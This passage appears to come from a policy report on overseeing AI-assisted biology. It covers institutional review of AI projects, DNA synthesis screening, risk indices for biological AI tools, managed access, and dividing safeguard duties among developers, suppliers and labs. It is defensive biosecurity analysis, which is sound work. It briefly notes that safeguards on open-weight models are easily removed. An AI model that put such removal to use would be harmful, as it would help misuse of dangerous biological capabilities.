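The institution can put its rules for uploading data to AI services into a single list of approved tools. For each tool, the list should also show which actions an agent may take and who is responsible for rechecking it. Scientists should be able to request a new tool on the same page as the list and get an answer within a week.

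The July policy requires each institution that works on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research to name an official contact. That person could also answer questions about AI, but people might hesitate to ask someone who must certify, under penalty of law, that grant applications are truthful. A biosafety officer or an experienced computational biologist could take informal questions first.

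The institution can use the required annual training to reach people who rarely enter a laboratory. Computational biologists could fill in the form for two invented projects and compare answers with experimental colleagues. An hour of this would teach them more about the review than slides listing the rules, and would show the biorisk team which questions people misunderstand.

Staff also need a way to report near misses, mistakes that could have caused harm but didn't. Suppose an AI agent submits the wrong DNA sequence to a supplier and a technician cancels the order. If she reports the mistake, another laboratory using the same agent can check its settings, but she may not report it if she fears blame.

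NIH's draft would let institutions send confidential near-miss reports to a new national centre. NIH would not use these reports for enforcement or funding decisions unless the event had caused a laboratory infection or a release into the environment. The centre is for laboratory biosafety, so it may not collect reports of mistakes made entirely on a computer, such as uploading sensitive sequences to an unapproved chatbot. Institutions should record those mistakes themselves.

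The protection also has limits. The draft would require institutions to publish reports of actual incidents, including many they don't have to report to NIH. Under the July policy, a scientist who fails to recognise and report unexpected dangerous research could lose federal funding. Someone who has just made a mistake may not know which rule applies.

An institution can promise not to punish people for honest mistakes that they report promptly, though it can't promise what a federal agency will do. The promise should not cover people who knowingly break the rules or hide what happened. The institution should expect the number of reports to rise at first, and managers shouldn't treat that as evidence that safety is getting worse.

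### Workload

Many biosafety committees already spend a lot of time on routine work. ABSA proposes dividing research into three tiers. Low-risk work would need only registration or a quick check by the biosafety officer, moderate-risk work would go to designated reviewers, and the full committee would focus on high-risk or unfamiliar projects. One ABSA member estimated that designated reviewers or the biosafety officer could approve 75% of the work at their institution.

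NIH's draft would let designated reviewers handle many lower-risk projects. The same approach would keep AI reviews manageable. At a university with 400 AI-assisted biology projects a year, the biosafety officer might spend five minutes reading each form and an hour on each of the 40 projects that need a conversation. Eight projects might go to the committee, where each would take six people two hours.

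(400 × 5 minutes) + (40 × 1 hour) + (8 × 6 people × 2 hours) ≈ 169 hours

Sending every project to the committee would take 4,800 hours. Each extra project it reviews adds 12 hours, so the saving depends on good triggers.

Some ABSA members worry about cutting too much. One warned that safety staff already struggle to get scientists to take low-level precautions seriously unless they can point to NIH's rules. Others agreed that even low-risk work should have some kind of registration. With a short form, the biosafety officer would at least know that a project exists.

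Even 169 hours is a lot for a biosafety officer with no spare time. ABSA wants institutions to support and fund biosafety oversight at a level comparable to that of the committees that protect human participants and research animals. If an institution adds AI to the officer's duties without adding staff, the officer will probably do all other reviews faster and less well.

### Expertise in AI

A bigger problem is that a committee that understands viruses well may not know what it means to retrain a model. The July policy requires members of the institutional review entity to have expertise in the life sciences, but it doesn't require expertise in AI. The membership rules in NIH's draft don't require a computational specialist either.

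ABSA's own recommendations don't mention AI. They support a system that covers "novel, engineered hazards", which would include organisms designed with AI, but this doesn't mean ABSA supports reviewing models before anyone makes anything. At least two members mentioned AI in their comments, and one wanted NIH to prepare for AI-driven platforms where people have limited oversight of how a design works. As of August 2026, ABSA International's list of public statements, *Position Statements, Reviews & Comments*, had no titles that mentioned AI.

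ABSA's general advice is that each committee's membership should reflect the research its institution does. A university with several groups building biological AI tools should therefore appoint a computational biologist, while a small college could share a consultant with its neighbours. NIH's draft would allow outside advisers and bar members from reviewing projects in which they take part. That restriction matters because the local AI expert may be working with many of the applicants.

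ABSA opposes making advanced degrees or credentials compulsory for biosafety officers, because the requirement would keep capable people out of the profession. Requiring AI qualifications would do the same. Officers need to recognise when a project involves something they can't judge, and to know whom to call, but they don't need to know how to train a model.

### Inconsistent judgements

Even experts may disagree about the same project. *Insights in biosafety and biosecurity 2024/2025* (Pillai, Morse and Bakanidze, 2026) summarises a study in which 18 expert reviewers and 49 synthetic biology students assessed four real projects using a modified US framework for dual-use research. The experts' ratings differed by up to four out of five levels. Four projects are too few to show how often experts disagree this much, but there is little reason to expect more agreement about AI, where reviewers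 have less experience.

The most serious objection to relying on institutions is that a scientist's chance of approval might depend more on her employer than on her project. ABSA wants a common framework for assessing risk regardless of who funds the research, with detailed guidance and continuing training. Individual members suggested a public database of research that NIH has already reviewed, and an online tool that would calculate a minimum biosafety level from an agent's properties.

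The database is more promising for AI-designed organisms because reviewers could see how others had handled a similar case and why. A calculator would give every institution the same answer, but they could all be wrong if the design did something its creators hadn't considered.

To make their judgements more reliable, committees should also have two reviewers rate a project separately before they discuss it, so that the more senior one doesn't settle the matter by speaking first. If their ratings differ by two levels or more, the reviewers should write down the reason and bring in a third person. Often they will have made different assumptions about what the team will release or what an agent can do, which they can settle by asking the principal investigator.

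NIH or ABSA could test whether this works by sending the same ten invented AI projects to 20 committees, training half the committees with worked examples, then sending all of them ten new projects. If the trained committees still disagreed widely, there would be a strong case for moving the riskiest decisions about AI models to a national body. The July policy already does this for potentially dangerous federally funded experiments.

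## Whether organisations adopt these practices voluntarily

Many of the practices described are optional. A university can review AI projects before NIH requires it to, and a DNA supplier can screen customers who receive no federal funding. But reviews and screening take staff time, and a competitor that skips them may be faster and cheaper.

### The arguments for norms and for requirements

Voluntary norms can take effect while governments are still drafting rules. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have screened orders for more than a decade, and *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) credits them with showing that screening is feasible on an industrial scale. IFP, an American think tank, published the essay, which was written by staff at Sentinel Bio, a philanthropy that funds screening projects.

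Specialists have also done work that governments left undone. For nearly 20 years, suppliers asked officials to say exactly which sequences to regulate, but no government gave enough detail. In 2024, suppliers, software developers and scientists began doing this themselves through a voluntary group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium. They have since classified more than 1.1 million sequences.

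A company can also correct a voluntary practice quickly. Google tightened Gemini's refusals within weeks, while suppliers waited 15 months longer than planned for the US government to replace its screening rules.

The main argument for requirements is that a supplier pays for screening while others get most of the benefit. According to IFP, many suppliers see little risk, because no one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon. If someone did, investigators might struggle to trace the DNA to the company that made it. A supplier that stops screening therefore saves money immediately and probably suffers no consequences.

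The public has much more to gain from screening. IFP, citing analyses by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reports that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, with a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. These estimates depend heavily on how likely a pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that risk, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Screening would still be worthwhile for society unless the estimated benefit were several times too high, but a supplier would receive almost none of that benefit.

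Christine Wormuth of NTI argues that a requirement would build on what responsible companies already do. Voluntary schemes have given lawmakers a tested procedure to copy, but these schemes don't cover companies that never join.

### What counts as adoption

Evidence of adoption varies in strength, from stated concerns to commitments, written policies and verified practice. The head of a DNA supplier may say that she worries about misuse, sign an industry pledge and give her staff a screening procedure, but only a test or an audit can show whether they follow the procedure when they are busy. There is much less evidence of verified practice than of the other three.

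AI companies are an exception, because BioTIER tested what their models did. With no law requiring a particular level of caution, some companies were very careful and others were careless.

The best-known pledge for developers of biological AI tools is the 2024 community statement from Responsible AI x Biodesign, a group of scientists who use AI to design proteins and other biological molecules. Carter and Butchello note that many developers have committed to addressing the risks of their tools, but these developers have had few resources for deciding which tools are risky or what to do about them. Nobody seems to have published how many signatories have kept the statement's commitments.

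A study of whether signatories assess the risks of their tools would be fairly easy to start. A researcher could check whether the paper or website for each tool that signatories have released since 2024 describes a risk assessment. This would miss unpublished assessments, so the researcher should also write to the developers to ask for them. A developer who can't produce an assessment when asked probably never made one.

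### Safeguards in biological AI tools

The Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools is the broadest attempt to find out which tools need protection. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published it in September 2025. The team searched for tools in eight categories, such as protein design and the prediction of pathogens' properties. They found 1,131 and chose 57 of the most advanced to examine more closely (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

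The team scored each of the 57 tools on the abilities that someone could misuse, and on its maturity and availability. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in each of the two higher groups.

| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the rating calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | A follow-up assessment, case by case |
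| Neither | 29 | 51% | Nothing immediately |

Several of the 13 red tools can predict mutations that may help a pandemic pathogen escape immunity. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that eight of the 13 are open source.

These percentages don't apply to all 1,131 tools, because the team chose the 57 for their advanced abilities. The index will also become outdated quickly, since Zakaria reports that most of the 57 had appeared in the 18 months before the research.

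Transformer reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. The survey behind this figure covered 375 tools, so about 11 had safeguards. The survey probably drew on the catalogue kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, by Villalobos and Atanasov, describes an earlier edition of the catalogue with more than 360 biology models.

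The 3% figure could be reasonable, because some tools, such as a model that predicts the stability of detergent enzymes, don't need safeguards. It would be more useful to know how many of the risky tools have them. *The Race We're Losing* (2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the Global Risk Index found no correlation between a tool's risk and its safeguards. If that is right, developers aren't focusing their precautions on the tools that need them most. But with only 57 tools, the analysis could easily have missed a weak relationship.

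The field has also grown since the count. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety*, a forum post, says Epoch AI now lists more than a thousand biological models. Someone should repeat the count on the larger list and report the results separately for each level of risk.

Outsiders can't do this for the red tools because, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, the index doesn't name the ones it assessed. Publishing the names would show malicious users which tools to look for, but without them, journals, funders and other scientists can't put pressure on the developers. The team behind the index could contact the 13 developers privately, ask what they have changed, and publish only the totals.

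RAND is building a replacement that it will update continuously, with summaries for the public and more detailed assessments for trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that suggests voluntary safeguards based on a model's characteristics and the developer's release plans. This would help the developers Carter and Butchello describe, who are willing to act but don't know how risky their tools are. The calculator won't certify that a model is safe, though, and a developer could enter answers that understate the risk.

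Companies often restrict their tools for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. Steph Guerra of RAND told Axios that many tools and much of the data at drug and biotechnology companies are proprietary, so access is already limited. She is more concerned about open tools from universities and research institutes. These institutions have the weakest commercial reason to restrict their tools and often have the least money to do it.

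Common norms are harder to spread because developers are based in many countries. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds that the United States and China account for most of the models in its database, which suggests that norms adopted in those two countries could cover much of the field. However, the 57 advanced tools in the risk index came from 24 countries, so an agreement between American and Chinese developers would still miss some of them.

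### How many DNA suppliers screen

There doesn't seem to be a reliable public figure for the share of DNA suppliers that screen their orders. IFP estimates that there are roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA, with 33% in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, but doesn't say how many screen.

Anyone who measures screening in future should state whether they counted companies or orders. If a few large suppliers handle most of the business, most orders could be screened even though most companies don't screen. The 2030 target is for more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers. Counting companies makes sense here because a malicious buyer needs only one unscreened order.

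Independent test orders are the best evidence of what suppliers do in practice. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, but other specialists disputed its methods. Researchers writing for IFP worked on one unpublished study and reviewed evidence from two more, carried out in 2023 and 2024, and say that these support the general finding. The organisers sensibly kept these studies private to avoid exposing weaknesses at particular companies, so outsiders can't check how many suppliers failed or how hard the tests were.

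Under the 2024 US framework, suppliers only had to state that they screened. According to IFP, later independent tests showed that some suppliers that said this didn't screen well enough. Self-certification is therefore weak evidence of how a supplier screens, even when the government asks for it.

A company can also meet a standard that has become outdated. Monrad and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that new laboratory techniques mean screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They also think that many current screening procedures may need updates for AI agents. A supplier that voluntarily adopted good practice in 2020 and never updated it would still count as a company that screens.

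### Why the target is 80%

IFP worked with Rocco Casagrande, a biotechnologist who specialises in preventing misuse, to model how much protection different levels of screening would provide. They found that raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% adds almost no protection. The benefit grows quickly once more than 50–60% of suppliers screen, and screening by 70–80% would meaningfully reduce the risk.

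A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose that a malicious buyer chooses suppliers at random, and that a share s of suppliers would catch the order. Each time a supplier catches it, there is a probability q that the police find the buyer or the buyer gives up. Otherwise the buyer tries again. Adding up the chances over repeated attempts gives:

share of malicious buyers stopped = (s × q) / (1 − s × (1 − q))

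If 80% of suppliers screen and 90% of those do it properly, s is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. The table keeps the 90% fixed and uses two invented values for q.

| Suppliers that screen | Buyers stopped if q is 10% | Buyers stopped if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 20% | 2% | 10% |
| 50% | 8% | 29% |
| 80% | 20% | 56% |

At the higher value of q, raising coverage from 10% to 20% stops about 5% more of the buyers, while each ten-point increase between 50% and 80% stops about 9% more. Slow voluntary growth from a low starting point would therefore bring little protection for years. With 80% coverage, raising q from 10% to 50% nearly triples the share of buyers stopped, so a supplier that refuses an order but tells nobody loses much of the benefit of refusing it.

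This version leaves out people who never place an order because they fear detection, so it probably understates the benefit of screening. It also assumes that buyers can't tell which suppliers screen. If they can, the share stopped falls towards zero, which is why IFP opposes public lists of companies that screen.

IFP supports its case for partial coverage by citing LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helped American police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, although fewer than 2% of cars had one. This is encouraging, but the comparison is imperfect because a car thief usually steals many cars, so a small risk with each one adds up, whereas someone planning an attack might need only one successful purchase.

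Requirements in a few places wouldn't quite reach the 80% target either. The United States, China and the European Union together have about 69% of gene-length suppliers. Even if every supplier there complied, reaching 80% would take similar laws in other countries or voluntary screening by some of their suppliers.

### What biosafety staff report

Research institutions have had dual-use rules for more than ten years, so their experience can show how well people follow a policy that depends on local judgement. In March and April 2024, an NIH-funded survey went to 1,096 biosafety and biosecurity professionals, and 541 answered at least some questions. The researchers analysed responses from the 520 who worked in the United States.

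Many institutions did more than federal policy required. Among academic respondents who answered the question, 52% said their institution reviewed dual-use experiments that the policy didn't cover. The figure was 27% among respondents from private companies, though only 44 of them answered.

Institutions with more biosafety staff seem more likely to do these extra reviews. Among respondents who were their institution's sole biosafety professional, 20% reported them, compared with 56% of those in teams of five or more. Hiring more people might not lead to more reviews, though, because large teams tend to work at institutions that do more high-risk research, and those institutions have more reason to look beyond the policy.

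Universities also seem to spend more readily on rules with legal penalties than on policies tied to funding. In the survey, academic staff rated financial support for enforcing the law on especially dangerous pathogens and toxins at 2.87 out of 5. They rated support for dual-use oversight, which is mostly a condition of federal funding, at 2.13, and support for oversight of potential pandemic pathogens, also a funding policy, at 1.83. The comparison is rough because the ratings are opinions about budgets, and laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens would need expensive security under any rules.

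Respondents rated the dual-use policy as only moderately effective, at 2.80 out of 5. The survey is a useful baseline for institutional oversight, but it covered pathogens and dual-use experiments, so it can't show how many institutions review AI models or limit what an agent may do. It also relied on staff accounts of their own workplaces, without any inspection.

*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a workshop on the 2024 dual-use policy, funded by the same NIH grant. The researchers brought together 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and scientists for two days in October 2024. They invited people through professional networks, so those who came may have been more engaged than most of their colleagues.

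Participants supported the policy's aims but often couldn't tell what it covered. One asked how anyone was supposed to define words such as "directly" and "reasonably". Another noted that a category about changing which hosts a microbe can infect, if read literally, would include routine experiments with *E. coli* across a whole campus. Participants expected two institutions to read the same text and reach different conclusions.

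The policy also required institutions to write risk mitigation plans without explaining what a good plan looked like. Participants didn't know whether a plan meant using a different organism, limiting what the team published, or stopping the project. One participant had asked federal officials for the extra guidance they had promised on DNA screening. The officials said there wouldn't be any, and asked to hear what the institution ended up doing.

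So a requirement can also fail to produce consistent practice. In effect, each institution had to invent its own norm and feared getting it wrong. Participants knew that a fixed list of pathogens would be clear but would soon go out of date. They mainly wanted real examples, with an explanation of what had worried the people who wrote the policy in each case. Examples would help even more with AI, since few biosafety officers have reviewed an AI model.

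### Six attempts at managed access

Carter and Butchello interviewed people from six organisations that had restricted access to biological data or tools, or were considering it. The six were:

- a small international organisation with sensitive material from a study of DNA screening;
- a small foundation that shares datasets for training AI;
- a US national laboratory working on defences against biological threats;
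- an international collaboration that develops vaccines;
- a funder that also builds biological models;
- a US national laboratory with a detailed model of how epidemics would spread.

The organisations had already shown some interest in restrictions, so they can't be used to estimate how common restrictions are. Their experience is more useful for explaining why a willing developer may still not adopt them.

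The two smallest organisations worried about the cost of staff time, hosting or legal fees. The national laboratories already had computers, lawyers and procedures for checking collaborators, and reported no such difficulty. A university group is usually more like the small foundation than the national laboratories, though it may have a legal office to help.

The foundation spent a lot of time and money finding a licensing approach that worked, because a single licence didn't suit everyone who contributed data. The vaccine collaboration also had to think about export controls and its own liability. Several interviewees wanted standard licences they could adapt. A funder could pay for these once and share them with hundreds of groups.

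Most of the organisations had to work out the risks for themselves. The biodefence laboratory organised its own consultation with experts because there was no established method for assessing the risks. The funder carried out detailed evaluations with outside specialists, released some of its smaller models and was still deciding how to handle any risky ones. The epidemic-modelling group had a much easier time because its government sponsor told it to restrict access. The group thought it would have struggled to decide alone.

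That decision made it harder for the group to publish, because few journals accept results from a model that readers can't examine. The same choice is very hard on young scientists who need papers to get a permanent job. Journals could lower this barrier by accepting managed access.

Three of the six (the screening organisation, the vaccine collaboration and the funder) were still working out their approach when interviewed. The other three had restrictions in place, and each had something besides general concern about biosecurity to support them. The foundation mainly wanted to give scientists time to publish or apply for patents before others could use their data. The biodefence laboratory had infrastructure and close government ties, and the epidemic-modelling group had instructions from its sponsor. With only six cases this could be chance, but it suggests that concern about misuse rarely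 leads to restrictions by itself.

### CEPI's platform

CEPI is trying to include biosecurity in its new AI platform, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, before most of the platform is built. The platform will use AI agents to speed up vaccine development, from detecting a new pathogen to preparing documents for regulators. Carter and Olsen explain in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that people who want the riskier data and tools will have to pass stricter checks.

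CEPI also plans to assess the risks of each dataset and model and protect the data in a federated system, where the data can stay with their owners. It may also use a separate AI agent to monitor for misuse. CEPI has asked RAND to identify ways someone might misuse the platform, so that CEPI can decide which protections to build first.

CEPI would need much of the access system even without biosecurity concerns. The platform will hold human genomes, clinical records and companies' confidential designs, so CEPI already needs legal agreements with its main users. Adding biosecurity terms to those agreements costs much less than drafting separate ones. Other organisations that handle patient or commercial data could do the same.

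The difficult part will be deciding fairly whom to trust. In March 2026, participants at a workshop in Nairobi told CEPI and WHO's African office that these decisions should take account of local circumstances and that oversight should be representative and transparent. A vaccine researcher who waits three weeks for approval during an outbreak might reasonably conclude that the system isn't meant for her. CEPI plans to write objective criteria in advance, which would also let it approve many users before an emergency.

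CEPI has gone beyond a pledge by including biosecurity in its 2027–2031 strategy and starting to design the controls. But technical development has only just begun, so there is no practice to verify yet.

The people who produced this evidence are also closely connected. Sarah Carter wrote NTI's framework with Butchello and advises CEPI on its platform. Sentinel Bio funded the framework, works with CEPI on the platform's biosecurity, and employs the people who wrote the DNA strategy. This is partly because the field is small. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on securing DNA synthesis. These connections are still a good reason to want evaluations from people with no stake in the proposals.

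### Which incentives seem to work

Some of the most direct evidence on voluntary adoption concerns buying rules. IFP spoke to at least one German supplier that began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US federal research grants. The United States could not require the supplier to screen, but the supplier's customers could have bought elsewhere if it didn't. This is a single reported case, and nobody has published a test of how well the supplier screens. It does fit the economics, since screening gained the supplier customers rather than driving them away.

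The same approach could work for AI tools. A funder could refuse to pay for work with a high-risk tool unless its developer had completed a risk assessment. Developers who skipped the assessment would then lose users. This would put less pressure on developers of free academic tools, who don't lose money when users leave, so funders would also need to require the assessment in grants for building those tools.

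Lower costs should also help. IFP describes a study in which AI-assisted checks on DNA customers cost $1.18 each, compared with $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order costs between $70 and $210. For a new customer placing one $70 order, the cost of the check would fall from 20% of the price to less than 2%. Suppliers wouldn't have to repeat the whole check for every order, so the difference would usually be smaller.

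The study is evidence that screening can become cheaper, but not that more suppliers will then adopt it. Some suppliers still don't screen even though free software for checking sequences already exists, and a company that sees no benefit in screening may decline to spend even $1.18 on it.

Cheaper checks could make a larger difference once screening is compulsory, because they would reduce complaints and the temptation to screen less carefully. IFP also suggests that scientists could prove their identity once and use the same credential with several suppliers and AI companies. This would save customers time and money, so they would have a reason to ask for it.

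The evidence for free hosting, standard licences and risk calculators is weaker. Developers say they would like them, and the case studies show why, but no one has offered them to one group of developers and compared its behaviour with that of a group that went without. CEPI could make a similar comparison among the tool developers it funds by giving half of them extra legal and technical help in the first year and the other half in the second.

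Public praise is harder to use in this field than in most because a list of suppliers that screen also shows which ones don't. The new US certification system has the same problem.

### Using the new US policy as a test

The US screening policy of November 2026 takes effect in stages until October 2027, which gives researchers a rare chance to measure how much a requirement adds to what suppliers already do voluntarily. They would need to start soon, because suppliers may change their procedures well before the final deadline.

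The researchers could compare suppliers that have many customers with federal grants with suppliers that have few. They would send both groups the same kinds of authorised test orders now and again after October 2027. The effect of the policy would be:

effect = (change among suppliers with many federally funded customers) − (change among suppliers with few)

Suppose the share of suppliers passing the tests rises from 50% to 85% in the first group and from 30% to 40% in the second. The estimated effect would be 35 − 10 = 25 percentage points. Subtracting the second group's improvement excludes gains that would have happened anyway, for example from better software.

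The comparison could make the policy look less effective than it was, because a supplier with few federally funded customers may start screening to attract more of them, as the German company did. The two groups may also differ in size and country, so the researchers should compare similar companies where they can.

There aren't many suppliers to test. With 50 in each group, the margin of error on those invented results would be about 25 percentage points either way, treating the four measurements as independent, so the estimate would be barely distinguishable from chance. Testing the same suppliers both times, sending each several orders, and including nearly every supplier that agrees to take part would make it more precise. But suppliers that agree may be the more careful ones, so a government agency with the power to test without permission would get a better answer.

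The tests should also include ordinary orders from legitimate scientists. If the pass rate rises but a student at a small college now waits three weeks for a harmless gene, the policy has met one of IFP's targets in a way that misses another. Researchers should publish totals for each group and give individual results only to the supplier and the authorities.

A similar test is possible for research institutions, which have until 16 January 2027 to set up the review bodies that the July policy requires. Researchers could repeat the 2024 survey just before that date and again a year later. This time they should ask whether anyone reviews AI models before release, who decides what an agent may do, and when someone last checked. They should then visit a random sample of the responding institutions and ask to see the records.

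## Who should carry which duty

Safeguards can fail when each organisation assumes that another will provide them, as Holko warned, so somebody has to decide who does what. At least four rules could be used to divide the work, and each puts most of the burden on a different party.

### Four rules for dividing the work

One rule gives the duty to whoever creates the capability, because developers know their models best and can test them before anyone else has a copy. Most of the burden would then fall on AI companies and the university groups that build biological AI tools. The rule fails when no single developer created the danger, for example when an AI agent combines several tools. It can also fail when someone retrains an open-weight model years after its developer has moved to another job.

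Lawyers and economists often prefer to give the duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 5,000 people download a free protein design tool and 50 of them later order a sequence of concern. IFP estimates that a human reviewer can check a customer for about $14, so checking everyone who downloads the tool would cost about $70,000, while checking the 50 orders would cost about $700. This rule therefore favours DNA screening. But DNA suppliers get little of the benefit, so they may not screen unless somebody requires or pays them to. The rule also doesn't cover attackers who don't need a supplier, such as a state with its own equipment.

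Sometimes the cheapest measure is to enforce protections that already exist. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development and Use* includes doing so for materials and equipment among its priorities.

A rule that gives the duty to whoever knows the user would put more of the burden on universities, employers and hosts that verify their customers. A university can tell a supplier that a scientist is real and that her project has approval, but it may not understand the design she has ordered. The rule would also do little about insiders, who have already passed the checks, and it would leave independent scientists with nobody to vouch for them.

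Profit is a better guide to who should pay for security measures than to who should carry them out. AI companies, DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories earn money from this research and can hire people to secure it. But many of the most worrying biological AI tools are free, and a company that profits from an AI-designed enzyme may have had no control over the tool that designed it.

These rules conflict less if one party can do the work and another can pay for it. The duty to act should go to whoever has the last good chance to stop an irreversible step, such as the developer before releasing an open-weight model or the supplier before shipping a DNA order. Whoever profits can pay, or a funder can if nobody profits.

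Duties should also grow with the danger. Chan and colleagues want to link capability thresholds to proportionate responsibilities. A three-person group with a high-risk virus model would then have more duties than a large company with a tool for detergent enzymes.

Governments can make these duties easier to accept. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) propose combining binding safety requirements with tax credits, preference in government purchasing and liability safe harbours, which protect a company from some lawsuits if it has met a set standard. This would reward careful companies, but some might do only what the standard requires, so officials would have to keep it up to date.

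### RAND's nine measures

The RAND strategy of August 2026 begins by dividing possible attackers into six types, from a person or small group with few resources to a state whose AI and biology research is close to America's, according to ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026). RAND (2026) groups its nine measures by how they would stop an attack.

| Aim | Number of measures | What they include | Attackers they suit best |
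|---|---|---|---|
| Limit access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open models, and managed access programmes and platforms | People with few resources or little expertise |
| Limit access to materials | 1 | Wider screening of products and customers | People with few resources or little expertise |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of AI use, and sharing of warning signs | Determined groups that can get around the barriers |
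| Deter an attack | 3 | Early warning, attribution (working out who was responsible) and rapid outbreak response | States and well-funded groups that fear getting caught or failing |

Matching measures to attackers matters because a defence that works against one may do nothing against another. Steph Guerra, the strategy's lead author, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that model safeguards might stop a lone actor but wouldn't by themselves slow a sophisticated state programme. A group driven by ideology, by contrast, may be fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter.

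Companies and laboratories can carry most of the duties that limit access. Governments should be responsible for deterring states, because a DNA supplier can't threaten a state. Hospitals and public health agencies also help deter attacks, because an attacker gains less from an outbreak that doctors can contain quickly.

Guerra's team also found that removing safeguards from capable open-weight models was easy and cheap. Requiring developers to train refusals into these models is therefore less useful than requiring it for hosted models.

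The strategy mainly covers events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19, which has killed about seven million people by confirmed counts. Guerra points out in a RAND podcast (2026) that the 1918 influenza pandemic killed an estimated 50 to 100 million, so an event of this size has happened before. The strategy covers local poisonings and laboratory accidents in much less detail, and organisations still need ordinary biosafety for those.

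ScholarPeer reports that the hardest measures need more than four years to build, so they wouldn't be ready before late 2030 even if work began in August 2026. Several measures would lose much of their effect if the United States acted alone. DNA screening and managed access already exist in some form, so organisations can take on those duties now.

RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* describes an attempt to turn nine such measures into plans. In May 2026, RAND and its partner Helena brought together 15 policy experts to work out what resources each measure would need, who would have to take part and what could go wrong. This is useful preparation, but it relies on expert judgement, and nobody has tested the measures together.

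Other specialists favour a similar approach. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy organisation, reports that experts at a meeting agreed that layers of defence are valuable in both AI and biology. They also said that poor measurements of AI's effect on biological work make it hard to design safeguards that will remain suitable as the technology changes.

### Combining weak warning signs

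A person who uses several AI models, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers leaves a little evidence with each, so no company can see all of it in its own records. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* explains that these signs may be ambiguous separately but form a worrying pattern together.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much combining them could help. Suppose that one user in a million means harm, and that each of three independent warning signs is ten times as common among such users as among everyone else:

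new odds = original odds × 10 × 10 × 10

After one sign, the chance that a user means harm is about 1 in 100,000, which hardly justifies a phone call. After three, it is about 1 in 1,000, which justifies a closer look. Because nearly all users with three signs would still be innocent, the first response should be to ask the user about the signs, not to close the account. A vaccine researcher might also show all three signs for the same harmless reason, which would make them weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

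RAND wants a shared system for this and says no company, agency or country can build it alone. The November 2026 screening policy provides one part, because verified screeners will report flagged DNA orders directly to the authorities. AI hosts need a similar place to report their concerns, and someone there has to compare those reports with the flagged orders.

An independent centre with government funding would be a sensible choice to run the system. Companies may not want to give customer records to a competitor, and foreign scientists may not want their records sent straight to a US agency. The centre should receive only cases that a person has already reviewed, delete them after a fixed period and let people correct mistakes. Governments would also have to clarify which records a company may legally share.

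### When safeguards fail together

Defence in depth works best when the safeguards have different weaknesses. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous attempts and their failures are independent, all three would miss the same attempt only one time in 1,000.

Now suppose that all the safeguards share a weakness that makes them fail together in 5% of attempts. For each safeguard to miss 10% overall, it must miss about 5.3% of the remaining attempts. The chance that all n safeguards fail is then:

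0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053ⁿ

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if failures are independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

Three safeguards that share the weakness let through about 50 times as many attempts as three independent ones. A fourth with the same weakness would stop almost no additional attempts, whereas one that missed 10% of attempts for unrelated reasons would cut the share that gets through from 5% to 0.5%.

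Safeguards can share a weakness when they rely on the same list of dangerous sequences, the same screening software or the same proof of identity. If a host, a DNA supplier and a cloud laboratory all rely on a university to vouch for a scientist, a mistake by the university affects all three. IFP's proposed shared credential has this drawback, so each organisation should also check something it can observe directly. The host can check how the person uses the model, the supplier can check the sequence, and the cloud laboratory can check the planned experiment.

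### One enzyme project from grant to publication

Suppose a federally funded group of three people at a small American university wants to design an enzyme that breaks down polyester in old clothes. They use an open-weight protein design tool, and an AI agent running on a hosted general-purpose model chooses which designs to test. They order 20 genes, which go to a cloud laboratory.

| When the duty falls due | Who acts | What they do | Who covers a lack of staff |
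|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool's release | Tool developer | Assesses possible misuse and publishes a short summary | An outside reviewer paid by the developer's funder |
| Before the grant application | Principal investigator | States whether the work meets the federal definitions of high-risk research | The university's research office |
| Before the award | Funder | Checks the statement and includes security costs in the budget | A specialist shared with other funders |
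| Before the agent starts | Company hosting the agent's model | Tests the model, filters requests and monitors use | An outside testing company, with high-risk functions off until it finishes |
| Before the agent can send work to the laboratory | Biosafety officer | Discusses the agent's permissions with the group | An officer at a neighbouring university |
| Before making the DNA | DNA supplier | Screens the sequences and the customer | A screening company that reviews orders for several suppliers |
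| Before the robots start | Cloud laboratory | Checks the customer, materials and whole procedure | An outside reviewer, with only routine work allowed in the meantime |
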